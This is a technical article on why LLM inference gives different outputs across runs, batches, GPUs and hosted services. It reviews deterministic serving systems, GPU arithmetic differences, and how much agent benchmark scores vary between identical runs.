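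Results are mixed for LLM-42 when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues ran eight workloads of 4,096 requests each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%, and LLM-42 was faster than that mode on seven of the eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues, who developed a competing system, found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when up to 256 requests ran at once and all of them needed checking. In their tests, the share of tokens discarded ranged from 18% on Qwen3-8B to 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny numerical change can select a different sub-network, after which the two computations differ much more.

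LLM-42 also can't yet reuse a conversation's cache from one turn to the next, because it adds numbers in a different order during prefill than during decode. An agent that resends its growing history before every tool call would have to process the whole history again each time.

### Fixing the shapes

Zhao and colleagues start from a similar observation about kernels but control the shapes in advance. They distinguish batch invariance from a weaker property, position invariance. Let X be a batch of n requests and Fₙ(X) the kernel's results. Batch invariance requires a request to get the same result in any batch of any size. Position invariance requires only that

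Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X)

for every reordering P of the requests. In other words, moving a request to another row moves its result but doesn't change it, as long as the size of the batch stays the same. Many fast kernels already have this property, including the standard ones for normalization and matrix multiplication.

CoRun handles prefill and decode separately. It processes each prompt alone, because prompts vary too much in length to share one fixed shape efficiently. For decode, it always runs a batch of the same size (256 in the tests) and fills empty places with dummy tokens. A request can then move between rows as others finish without changing its computed values. Two operations would still give results that depend on a request's position in the batch, so CoRun doesn't split attention during decode, and it combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order. It also ties the random number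 generator to the request instead of the row.

The argument for determinism goes token by token. Each request is prefilled alone, so its state after prefill is the same in any two runs. If the states match before a decode step, the fixed shape gives the same logits and the request's own random number selects the same token, so the states match again before the next step. Zhao and colleagues also tested 32 prompts on each of three models and found no differences, but they generated at most eight tokens per prompt. In the Feynman experiment, the first difference appeared at token 103, so a test this short could easily miss a fault. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the argument and on the kernels having the properties it assumes.

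Across three large models and six workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Gains were smallest on recorded traffic from a commercial service, in which a few answers were very long. Toward the end of that run, a single active request shared the batch with 255 dummies. When Zhao and colleagues tested just one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Prefill is also slow, because prompts have to wait their turn. When 256 requests arrived together in one run, the server spent 30 seconds on prompts before it began decoding. CoRun is therefore better suited to large offline jobs, such as running a benchmark, than to a chatbot with uneven traffic.

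Qi and colleagues apply the same idea to selected requests. Their system, BlockLock, gives a protected request a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, while other requests can vary in length and still share the prefill. At equal output, its latency was 53.5% to 55.0% lower than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The protection holds only if the request is rerun with the same batch size and row width.

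### Matching training to inference

Much of the demand for these methods comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment depends on the probability the model gave each token. The server generates an answer one token at a time, but the trainer usually recomputes these probabilities over the whole answer at once, often with different kernels. If the results differ, the model is in effect being trained on the output of a slightly different model. Xin and colleagues found that with ordinary kernels, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the recomputed values matched exactly. In one BF16 training setup taken from earlier work, the run collapsed with ordinary kernels but stayed stable when the trainer and server used the same kernels and settings. This shows that mismatches can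 cause a collapse, though one setup can't show how often they do. Using the same kernels and settings added 3% to the time for generating each token and up to 18% to the time for a full training step.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch-invariant kernels into both the training and the inference software for its V4 models. Its matrix kernels avoid splitting sums in most cases, and DeepSeek optimized them to match or beat standard split-K kernels in most major scenarios. One very small matrix makes splitting unavoidable, so the kernel for it stores the partial totals separately and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

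For attention, DeepSeek uses two kernels that give identical results. The first assigns each sequence to a single core. This works well when there are enough sequences to fill the GPU, but if 110 sequences run on 100 cores, the last ten leave 90 cores idle. The second kernel spreads each of the remaining sequences over several cores. Qin and colleagues note that it preserves the first kernel's order of accumulation, so the server can switch between the two without changing any bit of the output. DeepSeek describes the remaining overhead as negligible. Training needs further changes, because the step that calculates how to adjust the weights often uses atomic adds. DeepSeek instead gives each core its own storage for partial totals and adds them up afterwards in a fixed order.

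### Why the costs aren't comparable

None of these figures alone shows how much determinism slows a server. The drop from 527 to 194 TFLOPS is for one kernel, while a server's speed also depends on its other kernels, memory and scheduling. The 56% loss was measured on a whole server, but with only 11 requests. With thousands of requests, Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% for the same deterministic mode.

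CoRun's gain of 15% to 324% is measured against a different baseline, vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, that mode reduced throughput by up to 74%. After a 74% reduction, a system would need a gain of about 285% to return to ordinary speed, so a large percentage gain may reflect the slowness of the baseline more than the speed of the new system.

The models, hardware and software versions also differ. Gond and colleagues measured performance on an 8-billion-parameter model, and Zhao and colleagues on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Even within the tests by Xin and colleagues, latency with the built-in modes was 1.67 to 10.3 times the ordinary latency, depending on the server, model and workload. To know the slowdown for a particular service, an operator has to measure it there.

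### What the production modes deliver

In September 2026, Qin and colleagues tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang meet their definition of determinism. They ran each mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On a single H200 GPU, they compared complete sets of logits for the same text and counted two sets as matching only if every bit agreed.

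The tests varied how the server processed text. The server ran prompts alone and in batches of up to eight, and processed them whole and in chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens. The tests compared prefill with decode by having the server generate a response and then giving the same text to a second server as a prompt. For cache reuse, they compared an empty cache with one that an earlier request had filled.

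On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic settings matched on all 784 pairs. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton kernel, matched on every batching and chunking test and on 13 of 14 cache reuse tests, but on only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode. On Gemma3-4B, all four settings had mismatches in every category, and the table shows how many pairs matched.

| Server and setting | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
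|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The deterministic modes did much better than the defaults on batching and cache reuse. But vLLM's mode made no difference on chunking, and three of the four settings did not improve agreement between prefill and decode.

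Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to specific causes. Gemma 3, unlike Llama 3.1, limits attention in some layers to a window of recent tokens. Whether the FlashAttention-3 kernel enforces this window depends on the longest context in the batch, and this also affects how the kernel divides its sums. A long prompt can therefore change the result of a short request in the same batch. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains the poor result even on Llama. In vLLM's Triton kernel, the way the server divides a prompt determines whether the kernel processes blocks of masked tokens. Processing such a block can alter a running value, which changes later rounding.

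The counts don't show how often a user would see different text, because most small differences in the logits leave the chosen token unchanged. The prompts were also random sequences with lengths near the points where servers and kernels change their behavior, so they were more likely than ordinary prompts to expose a fault.

Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily as bugs. A server in "deterministic mode" avoids certain known sources of variation, but whether it returns identical bits depends on the model, the attention kernel and what changes between runs. The comparison between prefill and decode is particularly important for agents because an agent's earlier output enters the cache during decode. If the server discards those cache entries to free memory, it has to recompute them in prefill. On Gemma3-4B, under most of the deterministic settings,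 this recomputation would almost always change the logits.

### Vosti's design and proof

Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, may change how it groups requests and where it stores data, but it must keep the arithmetic for each token the same. It chooses its kernels and tile sizes when it starts, based only on the model and the hardware. If a request needs a configuration outside this set, Vosti rejects the request instead of searching for another kernel.

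Vosti also restricts which cached results a request can reuse. Like other servers, it finds possible matches using hashes (short codes calculated from the text). Different texts can occasionally have the same hash, so Vosti then compares the tokens themselves, their position and the stored page that precedes them. It also selects which stored results to reuse before it registers any that the current step will produce, so a request can't read unfinished values.

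The proof has two parts. The first concerns the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. Its central claim is that every usable cache entry equals the value that the model would compute from scratch:

cached value at position p = f(W, t₁ … tₚ),

where W is the configuration and t₁ to tₚ are the tokens up to that position. A program called Verus checks that if this holds before a step of the engine, it also holds afterwards, whether the step adds, shares or discards entries. It follows that the logits depend only on the configuration and the request's own text. The proof takes about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of engine and model code, and Verus checks it in under a minute.

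In the second part, a separate program compares two runs of the same kernel, such as one with a full batch and one with a single request. For matrix multiplication, it pairs the request's row in the batch with the only row in the other run. Both totals start at zero and each step adds the same products in the same order, so the totals stay equal. Attention needs an additional argument because one run may visit blocks that the token isn't allowed to use. Vosti's kernel leaves its running totals unchanged in such blocks, so the extra visits have no effect, which avoids the problem in vLLM's Triton kernel.

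The proof depends on several unproven assumptions. The kernel checker assumes that the Triton compiler translates the source code faithfully and that the GPU executes it as expected. Nobody has proved the checker correct, and Verus accepts its conclusions about the kernels as assumptions. The proof also assumes that its two parts describe the same data in the same way. The attention proof assumes that certain intermediate values are finite, which Vosti doesn't check at runtime. The kernel gives forbidden tokens a weight of zero, but zero times infinity is not zero in floating-point arithmetic, so an infinite value in a forbidden token could still affect the result.

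Vosti matched on all 5,488 pairs tested across seven Llama and Gemma models, which is consistent with the proof. In a simulated agent workload of four conversations with six turns each, it ran 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both servers' default modes. The workload favored Vosti because each later turn added only 256 tokens of input and produced 768 of output. Vosti is slower than both servers at prefill, so an agent that reads long files or web pages would probably benefit less. It also runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest open models.

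## Does the guarantee survive new hardware, new software or a hosted service?

The guarantees described so far apply to one configuration. Vosti, for example, chooses its kernels for a particular model and GPU, and its proof covers repeated runs on that setup. If an operator switches to a newer GPU, updates a library or moves to a hosted service, the same prompt may no longer give the same bits.

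### Why two GPUs disagree

A library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one according to the GPU and the shape of the matrices. As Cooper, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device usually gets the same result every time, but nothing ensures that two types of GPU use the same kernel. The choice can depend on the number of cores. Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule, which splits each sum into parts to keep the cores busy, to a matrix multiplication from a language model. Because the GPUs have different numbers of cores, the rule split each sum into two parts on an A100 (108 cores), eight on an L40S (142 cores) and 16 on an H100 (114 cores).

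Many programs also tune themselves by timing several versions of a kernel on the local GPU and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs for nine matrix shapes, and the same settings were fastest on every GPU for only three shapes. When they repeated the search on one A100, the fastest settings changed for one shape because two candidates were almost equally fast. A server that tunes itself at startup can therefore end up with a different configuration after a restart. Not every setting affects the numbers, though. The outputs matched across the three GPUs on seven of the nine shapes, even though each GPU used its own fastest settings.

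Even the same kernel can give different results on two GPUs because of their tensor cores, the specialized units that do most of a model's matrix multiplication. Nvidia doesn't document their arithmetic in full. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes the company's manual, which calls the "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs" unspecified. (Subnormal numbers are those too close to zero for the usual format.)

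Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out the order of addition by experiment. A tensor core adds several products at a time. It first lines them up with the largest one and cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right. In each test, they gave one group of products very large values that cancel out, and gave all the others tiny values. If the hardware adds that group separately, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, so the tiny ones are kept. If it adds everything together, the tiny values are lost. By trying every possible group, they found that an A100 adds the first eight of 16 products to the running total and then adds the other eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once.

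Suppose the first of 16 products is 1,048,576, the second is −1,048,576, the ninth is 1/64, and the rest are zero. The exact sum is 1/64. An A100 adds the first eight products, gets zero, and then adds 1/64, which gives the correct answer. An H100 aligns all 16 products to the largest one. At that scale, the smallest value it can keep is 1/32, so it drops the 1/64 and returns zero.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) extended this kind of analysis to 11 GPUs in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. The table shows how many 16-bit products some of these GPUs add at once, and how many binary places they keep when aligning the products.

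| GPU | Products added at once (16-bit) | Places kept (16-bit) | Places kept (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | No 8-bit floating-point support |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | No 8-bit floating-point support |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 16 | 25 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

With 16-bit inputs, the tensor cores of an A100 and an L40S follow the same rules, and so do those of an H100 and a B200. An operator who replaces an H100 with a B200 may therefore see no change from the tensor cores when running a 16-bit model, but should expect a change when running an 8-bit model.

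Arithmetic can be deterministic even when it is undocumented. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that imitates the tensor cores on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPU exactly on 100,000 random matrix multiplications. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their own models of GPU arithmetic with real GPUs on up to 10 million random inputs. Such tests can miss rare cases, and they had to correct how their models handled extremely small numbers after a user reported a mismatch. Both projects reproduce only matrix multiplication, not the output of a whole language model.

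### Twelve configurations, one model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences affect a model's answers in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They ran each of four models with greedy decoding on five sets of math and coding problems, using 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

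The most unstable result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The paper's tables show that the standard deviation of its 12 scores was 9.15 percentage points in BF16. The paper's summary reports this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and some later accounts repeat the figure as if it were the gap between the best and worst scores.

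The gap between the best and worst scores was much larger. On the A100s alone, the six configurations scored between 36.7% and 53.3%, or 11 to 16 problems out of 30. The six L40S scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which on a 30-problem test implies a gap of at least seven problems, or 23 points, between the highest and lowest.

The 9,000-token figure for response length is also a standard deviation. For each problem, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answer's length across the 12 configurations, then averaged the results over the problems. The average was 9,190 tokens for this model, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long chain of reasoning before it answers and had a much lower length limit.

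A single score on 30 problems is imprecise. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points from chance alone. Changing the configuration seems to have had much the same effect as drawing a new sample of answers. It changed individual answers but did not noticeably change how good the model was. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem at temperature 0.7, the same model's average accuracy in BF16 stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% on all six A100 configurations.

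More precise arithmetic, 32-bit floating point (FP32), made this model's greedy score repeatable at 43.3% in every configuration. That is about 11 points below its average when sampling, so the repeatable score alone gives a poor idea of how often the model solves these problems. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many times and reporting error bars when there is enough computing power, and using FP32 for a single greedy run when there isn't.

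Even in FP32, this model's outputs differed across the 12 configurations on 24% of the problems in the hardest coding set, compared with 100% in BF16.

### LayerCast

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as running it in BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to avoid some of this overhead. It stores the weights for the model's matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before multiplying in that format. Only one matrix at a time needs the extra space, so memory use is 34% lower than with FP32 throughout. The conversion can't restore digits that the weights have already lost, but it prevents further rounding to BF16 during the computation, which is where different orders of addition cause most of the differences in output.

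LayerCast leaves the order of addition to the GPU's library, so it reduces the differences but does not remove them. Cooper and colleagues tested this by running seven matrix multiplications with the same inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S produced different bits on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. The tensor cores in the A100 and L40S follow the same rules, so the disagreement between those two must come from the choice of kernel.

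Whenever two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the numbers in the result differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Such differences rarely change a token. Cooper and colleagues estimated how rarely by comparing the margin between the top two tokens with the amount by which a change of GPU shifts that margin. Their models had a clear favorite at most positions, but for small margins they found a simple rule. The probability that a margin is below x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size s can overturn a margin smaller than s, but only if it goes in the right direction, which happens about half the time. The chance that a given token changes is therefore roughly

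p ≈ ½ρs,

and the chance of at least one change in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With BF16, a change of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063. If ρ is 0.1, then p is about 0.3%, and an answer of 500 tokens has a 79% chance of changing somewhere. With LayerCast, the typical shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018. The chance of a change is then about 1% for an answer of 10,000 tokens and about 59% over a million tokens, which an agent could generate in a long series of tasks. These figures are rough because they use the typical shift instead of the full range. Cooper and colleagues used the full range, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured.

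Because the relationship is proportional, ten times more precision gives one-tenth as many changes, and only exact agreement eliminates them.

### ReproFuse

Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to get exact agreement. It replaces LayerCast's matrix multiplications with kernels that follow four rules.

The kernels multiply and add with the GPU's general-purpose cores instead of its tensor cores. The general-purpose cores follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard specifies the result of each operation to the last bit, so every GPU that implements it correctly gets the same answer.

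Their settings also depend only on the shape of the matrices and aren't tuned to the local GPU, so a given shape gets the same settings on every device.

When a kernel splits a sum, the number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, not on the number of cores. A second kernel then adds the partial totals in a fixed order, as in DeepSeek's software. For comparison, Cooper and colleagues tried a version that combined the parts with atomic adds. In most tests of that version, 50 runs on the same GPU gave 50 different results.

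Finally, the kernels are batch-invariant only for batches of up to 64 requests. At 65, ReproFuse switches to the settings it uses for long prompts, which changes the output bits.

ReproFuse gave identical bits on all three GPUs for the seven multiplications on which LayerCast gave different results. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four sets of math and science questions and counted the problems on which at least two of the GPUs produced different text. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four sets.

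| Model | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% to 100% | 0% to 0.51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% to 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% to 100% | 0% to 0.51% | 0% to 0.08% |

The 0.08% for ReproFuse came from a single problem. At one position, the top two tokens were exactly tied on the H100, but one scored very slightly higher on the other two GPUs. The final answer was the same on all three.

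Cooper and colleagues traced this difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. ReproFuse also leaves normalization, position encoding and the final choice of token to the serving software, which may use different kernels on different GPUs. With ReproFuse, the text is almost always identical across these GPUs, but the logits are less consistent. The margin between the top two tokens was bitwise identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between either of them and the H100.

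ReproFuse is also faster than LayerCast, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S. LayerCast writes a full FP32 copy of each weight matrix to memory and reads it back. ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the kernel, so it moves about half as much data.

However, ReproFuse is slow compared with kernels that use tensor cores. Cooper and colleagues compared it with TF32, a tensor-core format that rounds FP32 inputs to 11 significant binary digits. A typical matrix multiplication was 2.4 times slower without tensor cores during decode and 5.6 times slower during prefill. Avoiding tensor cores also removes much of the reason to buy an expensive GPU. In one test with 32 requests, the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of five types of matrix multiplication because it has more general-purpose arithmetic capacity.

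TF32 kernels would not have given the same guarantee. When Cooper and colleagues used them, the A100 and L40S agreed on all nine shapes, but the H100 disagreed with both on all nine. The findings of Khattak and Mikaitis would predict this, since the A100 and L40S also share their TF32 arithmetic.

### Splitting a model across several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so servers often divide each weight matrix among several. For some matrices, each GPU computes part of every sum and the server combines the partial totals. Changing the number of GPUs regroups the sum, just as changing the number of parts within one GPU does, so the rounded total can change too.

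Combining the partial totals in a fixed order, as CoRun does, makes repeated runs agree on the same number of GPUs, but a run on two GPUs can still differ from a run on four. Yuan and colleagues report that, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 math problems, LayerCast scored 86.8% on two A100s and 86.6% on four at each of three batch sizes, a difference of one problem. In BF16, the scores ranged from 85.4% to 88.6% with no clear pattern.

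Using more GPUs doesn't always make the output less stable. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied between batch sizes. It usually varied more with four GPUs than with two on L40S GPUs, but often varied less on A100s.

In principle, a server could give the same result on different numbers of GPUs by fixing the grouping in advance. Suppose it always divides a sum into eight parts and combines the partial totals p₁ to p₈ as

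((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each. The grouping and rounding stay the same as long as the server also combines the results from different GPUs in this order and each GPU uses the same arithmetic within its parts. ReproFuse's rules don't ensure this, because the number of parts depends on the length of the sum on each GPU, which shrinks when the sum is divided among several GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran all their tests on a single GPU.

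### Software updates and changed prompts

A software update can change the order of addition on the same hardware. ReproFuse fixes its own settings but relies on the Triton compiler to translate them into GPU instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that several settings, such as tile width, had no effect on the result. They warn that this describes one version of Triton and that the specification doesn't guarantee it. Every machine in their tests ran the same versions of PyTorch, CUDA and Triton, so the results show agreement across hardware but don't cover other software versions.

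The choice of instruction can also affect the results. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers in two ways. One instruction uses the GPU's 8-bit tensor cores, which keep 13 binary places. Another converts the inputs to 16 bits and uses the 16-bit tensor cores, which keep 25. A library that switched between them would change the results even with the same GPU, weights and number format.

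Settings meant to prevent such differences don't always affect every part of the software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a switch that turns off TF32. Cooper and colleagues turned it off on all their machines, but the switch had no effect on kernels written in Triton, which continued to use TF32 unless the code for each multiplication specified standard arithmetic. An operator who checked only the switch would have believed that the server was computing in FP32, when its error in this test was more than 80 times larger than with FP32.

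The prompt can also change without the user noticing. Before a chat model receives a message, software inserts it into a template that marks who is speaking and may add instructions. The Llama-3.2 template normally includes the current date, so when an experiment by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the same question reached the model as a different sequence of tokens. Up to 37.6% of the outputs then appeared to differ between GPUs, but none differed when the date was fixed. Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the date in all their reported tests.

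When the inputs differ, different outputs aren't a failure of determinism, but anyone who compares only the questions and answers could easily mistake them for one. Recording the exact tokens the model received and comparing those first avoids this mistake. This check matters even more for agents than for chatbots, because agents' prompts often include dates, file listings and other details that change between runs.

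### What a customer of a hosted service can fix

Someone who runs an openly available model can keep the same weights, software and GPU for as long as the hardware lasts. A customer of a hosted model writes the prompt and may be able to choose a dated version of the model, a temperature and a seed, but the provider chooses the GPUs, kernels and batch sizes, and can change them without changing the model's name. Rabanser and colleagues found that some reasoning models don't let the customer set the temperature.

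A small test by the German consultancy trendig illustrates the limits of these settings. For *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to make a language model repeat itself"), a tester sent one short question to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 100 times under each of six settings. The tester specified the version dated April 14, 2025, and sent the requests one after another so that they wouldn't share a batch with each other.

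| Temperature | Seed | Different answers in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27 |
| 0 | Same for every call | 30 |
| 0 | Different for every call | 27 |
| 1 | None | 100 |
| 1 | Same for every call | 26 |
| 1 | Different for every call | 100 |

At temperature 1, fixing the seed reduced the number of different answers from 100 to 26. But neither a fixed seed nor temperature 0 produced the same answer every time. The answers differed in wording, not just in punctuation or capitalization.

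The likely explanation is that the model's logits varied between calls. At temperature 0, a small variation can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. It can also change the output when a program samples with a fixed seed. To sample a token, the program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and pick the token whose interval contains a random number. The seed fixes the random number, but a small change in the logits moves the boundaries between intervals, so the program can pick a different token if the number lies close to a boundary.

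The test can't show why the logits varied. Requests from other customers may have changed the batch size, or different calls may have gone to different types of GPU. It also covers only one prompt and one model, so the figure of about 27 answers in 100 is weak evidence about other services. The test does show that a dated version, a fixed seed and temperature 0 together don't guarantee identical text on this service.

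Dated model versions are still useful because they prevent the provider from replacing the model with a newer one under the same name. That protection ends when the provider retires the version. A customer who saved the prompts and answers can still read them, but can no longer run the prompts on that model.

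## How much do agents differ between identical runs?

Rewording usually does no harm in a chatbot's answer, but an agent that rewords a step may then open a different file or call a different tool. Researchers measure how often this changes the result by giving an agent the same task several times, restoring the starting conditions before each run, and counting the successes.

### Scoring repeated attempts

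Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Two related scores cover k attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k. If every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

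Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state. A shop can't process a refund five times and keep the best result, so it needs an agent that gets it right every time.

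In practice p is unknown, and experimenters estimate both scores from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard formulas for a task with c successes in m runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Since only two runs failed, every group of five contains at least one success, and pass@5 is 100%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

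Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on pass@5 and pass^5. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 60% on both. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task on every run has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first agent much easier to manage, because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and either fix the failures or assign those tasks to someone else.

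### 60,000 runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured these scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. The agent edits a project's code, and automated tests check whether the problem is solved. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent's loop and supply its tools). Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym has more features.

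Each of the six agents ran all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero. These 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, with an average of about 31 tool calls each. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at recommended temperature | Score at temperature zero |
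|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The gap was largest for Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature zero, which solved between 60.6% and 66.6% of the tasks, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either figure.

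A total score over 500 tasks hides most of the variation between runs, because extra successes on some tasks offset extra failures on others. If an agent solved 200 of the tasks half the time and got the same result on each of the other 300 every time, its score would have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points.

Scores over five attempts show much more variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. In a typical group of five runs, the agent solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and got mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0.2 was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but got mixed results on 27.1% of the tasks.

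Neither agent had the same chance of success on every task. If DeepSWE-preview's chance of solving each task had been 34.4%, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. It solved some tasks in every run, others in none, and many in only some of the runs.

Consistency also depends on the scaffold. At temperature zero, five attempts raised Devstral-2's score with R2E-Gym by 24.9 points, from 35.4% to about 60%, which was the largest such gain in the study. With nano-agent, the same model solved 63.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. (The paper's introduction describes the 24.9 points as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance. It is the gap between pass@1 and pass@5, and the gap between pass^5 and pass@5 can be much wider, as the 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview show.)

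### Comparing two agents

Researchers often report an improvement of two or three points based on one run per agent. The standard deviation between runs of these agents is typically 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than two points about a third of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. For a true difference of Δ points and a standard deviation of σ, each agent needs about

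n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. With σ at 1.5, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs. Whether the better agent would also be better on a different set of tasks is a separate question, and more runs on the same tasks can't answer it.

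OpenAI concluded from an audit in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

Flaws in the tests make it hard to interpret a score of 34% as a level of skill, but they don't undermine the finding that results vary. Bjarnason and colleagues compared each agent with itself on the same tasks and tests. A faulty test that rejects a patch in one run should reject the same patch in the next, so a changed result normally means the agent wrote a different patch. The flaws do make the amount of variation less certain, because a test that accepts only some correct solutions can pass one patch and fail another that differs only in harmless ways.

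### Temperature zero didn't make the agents repeatable

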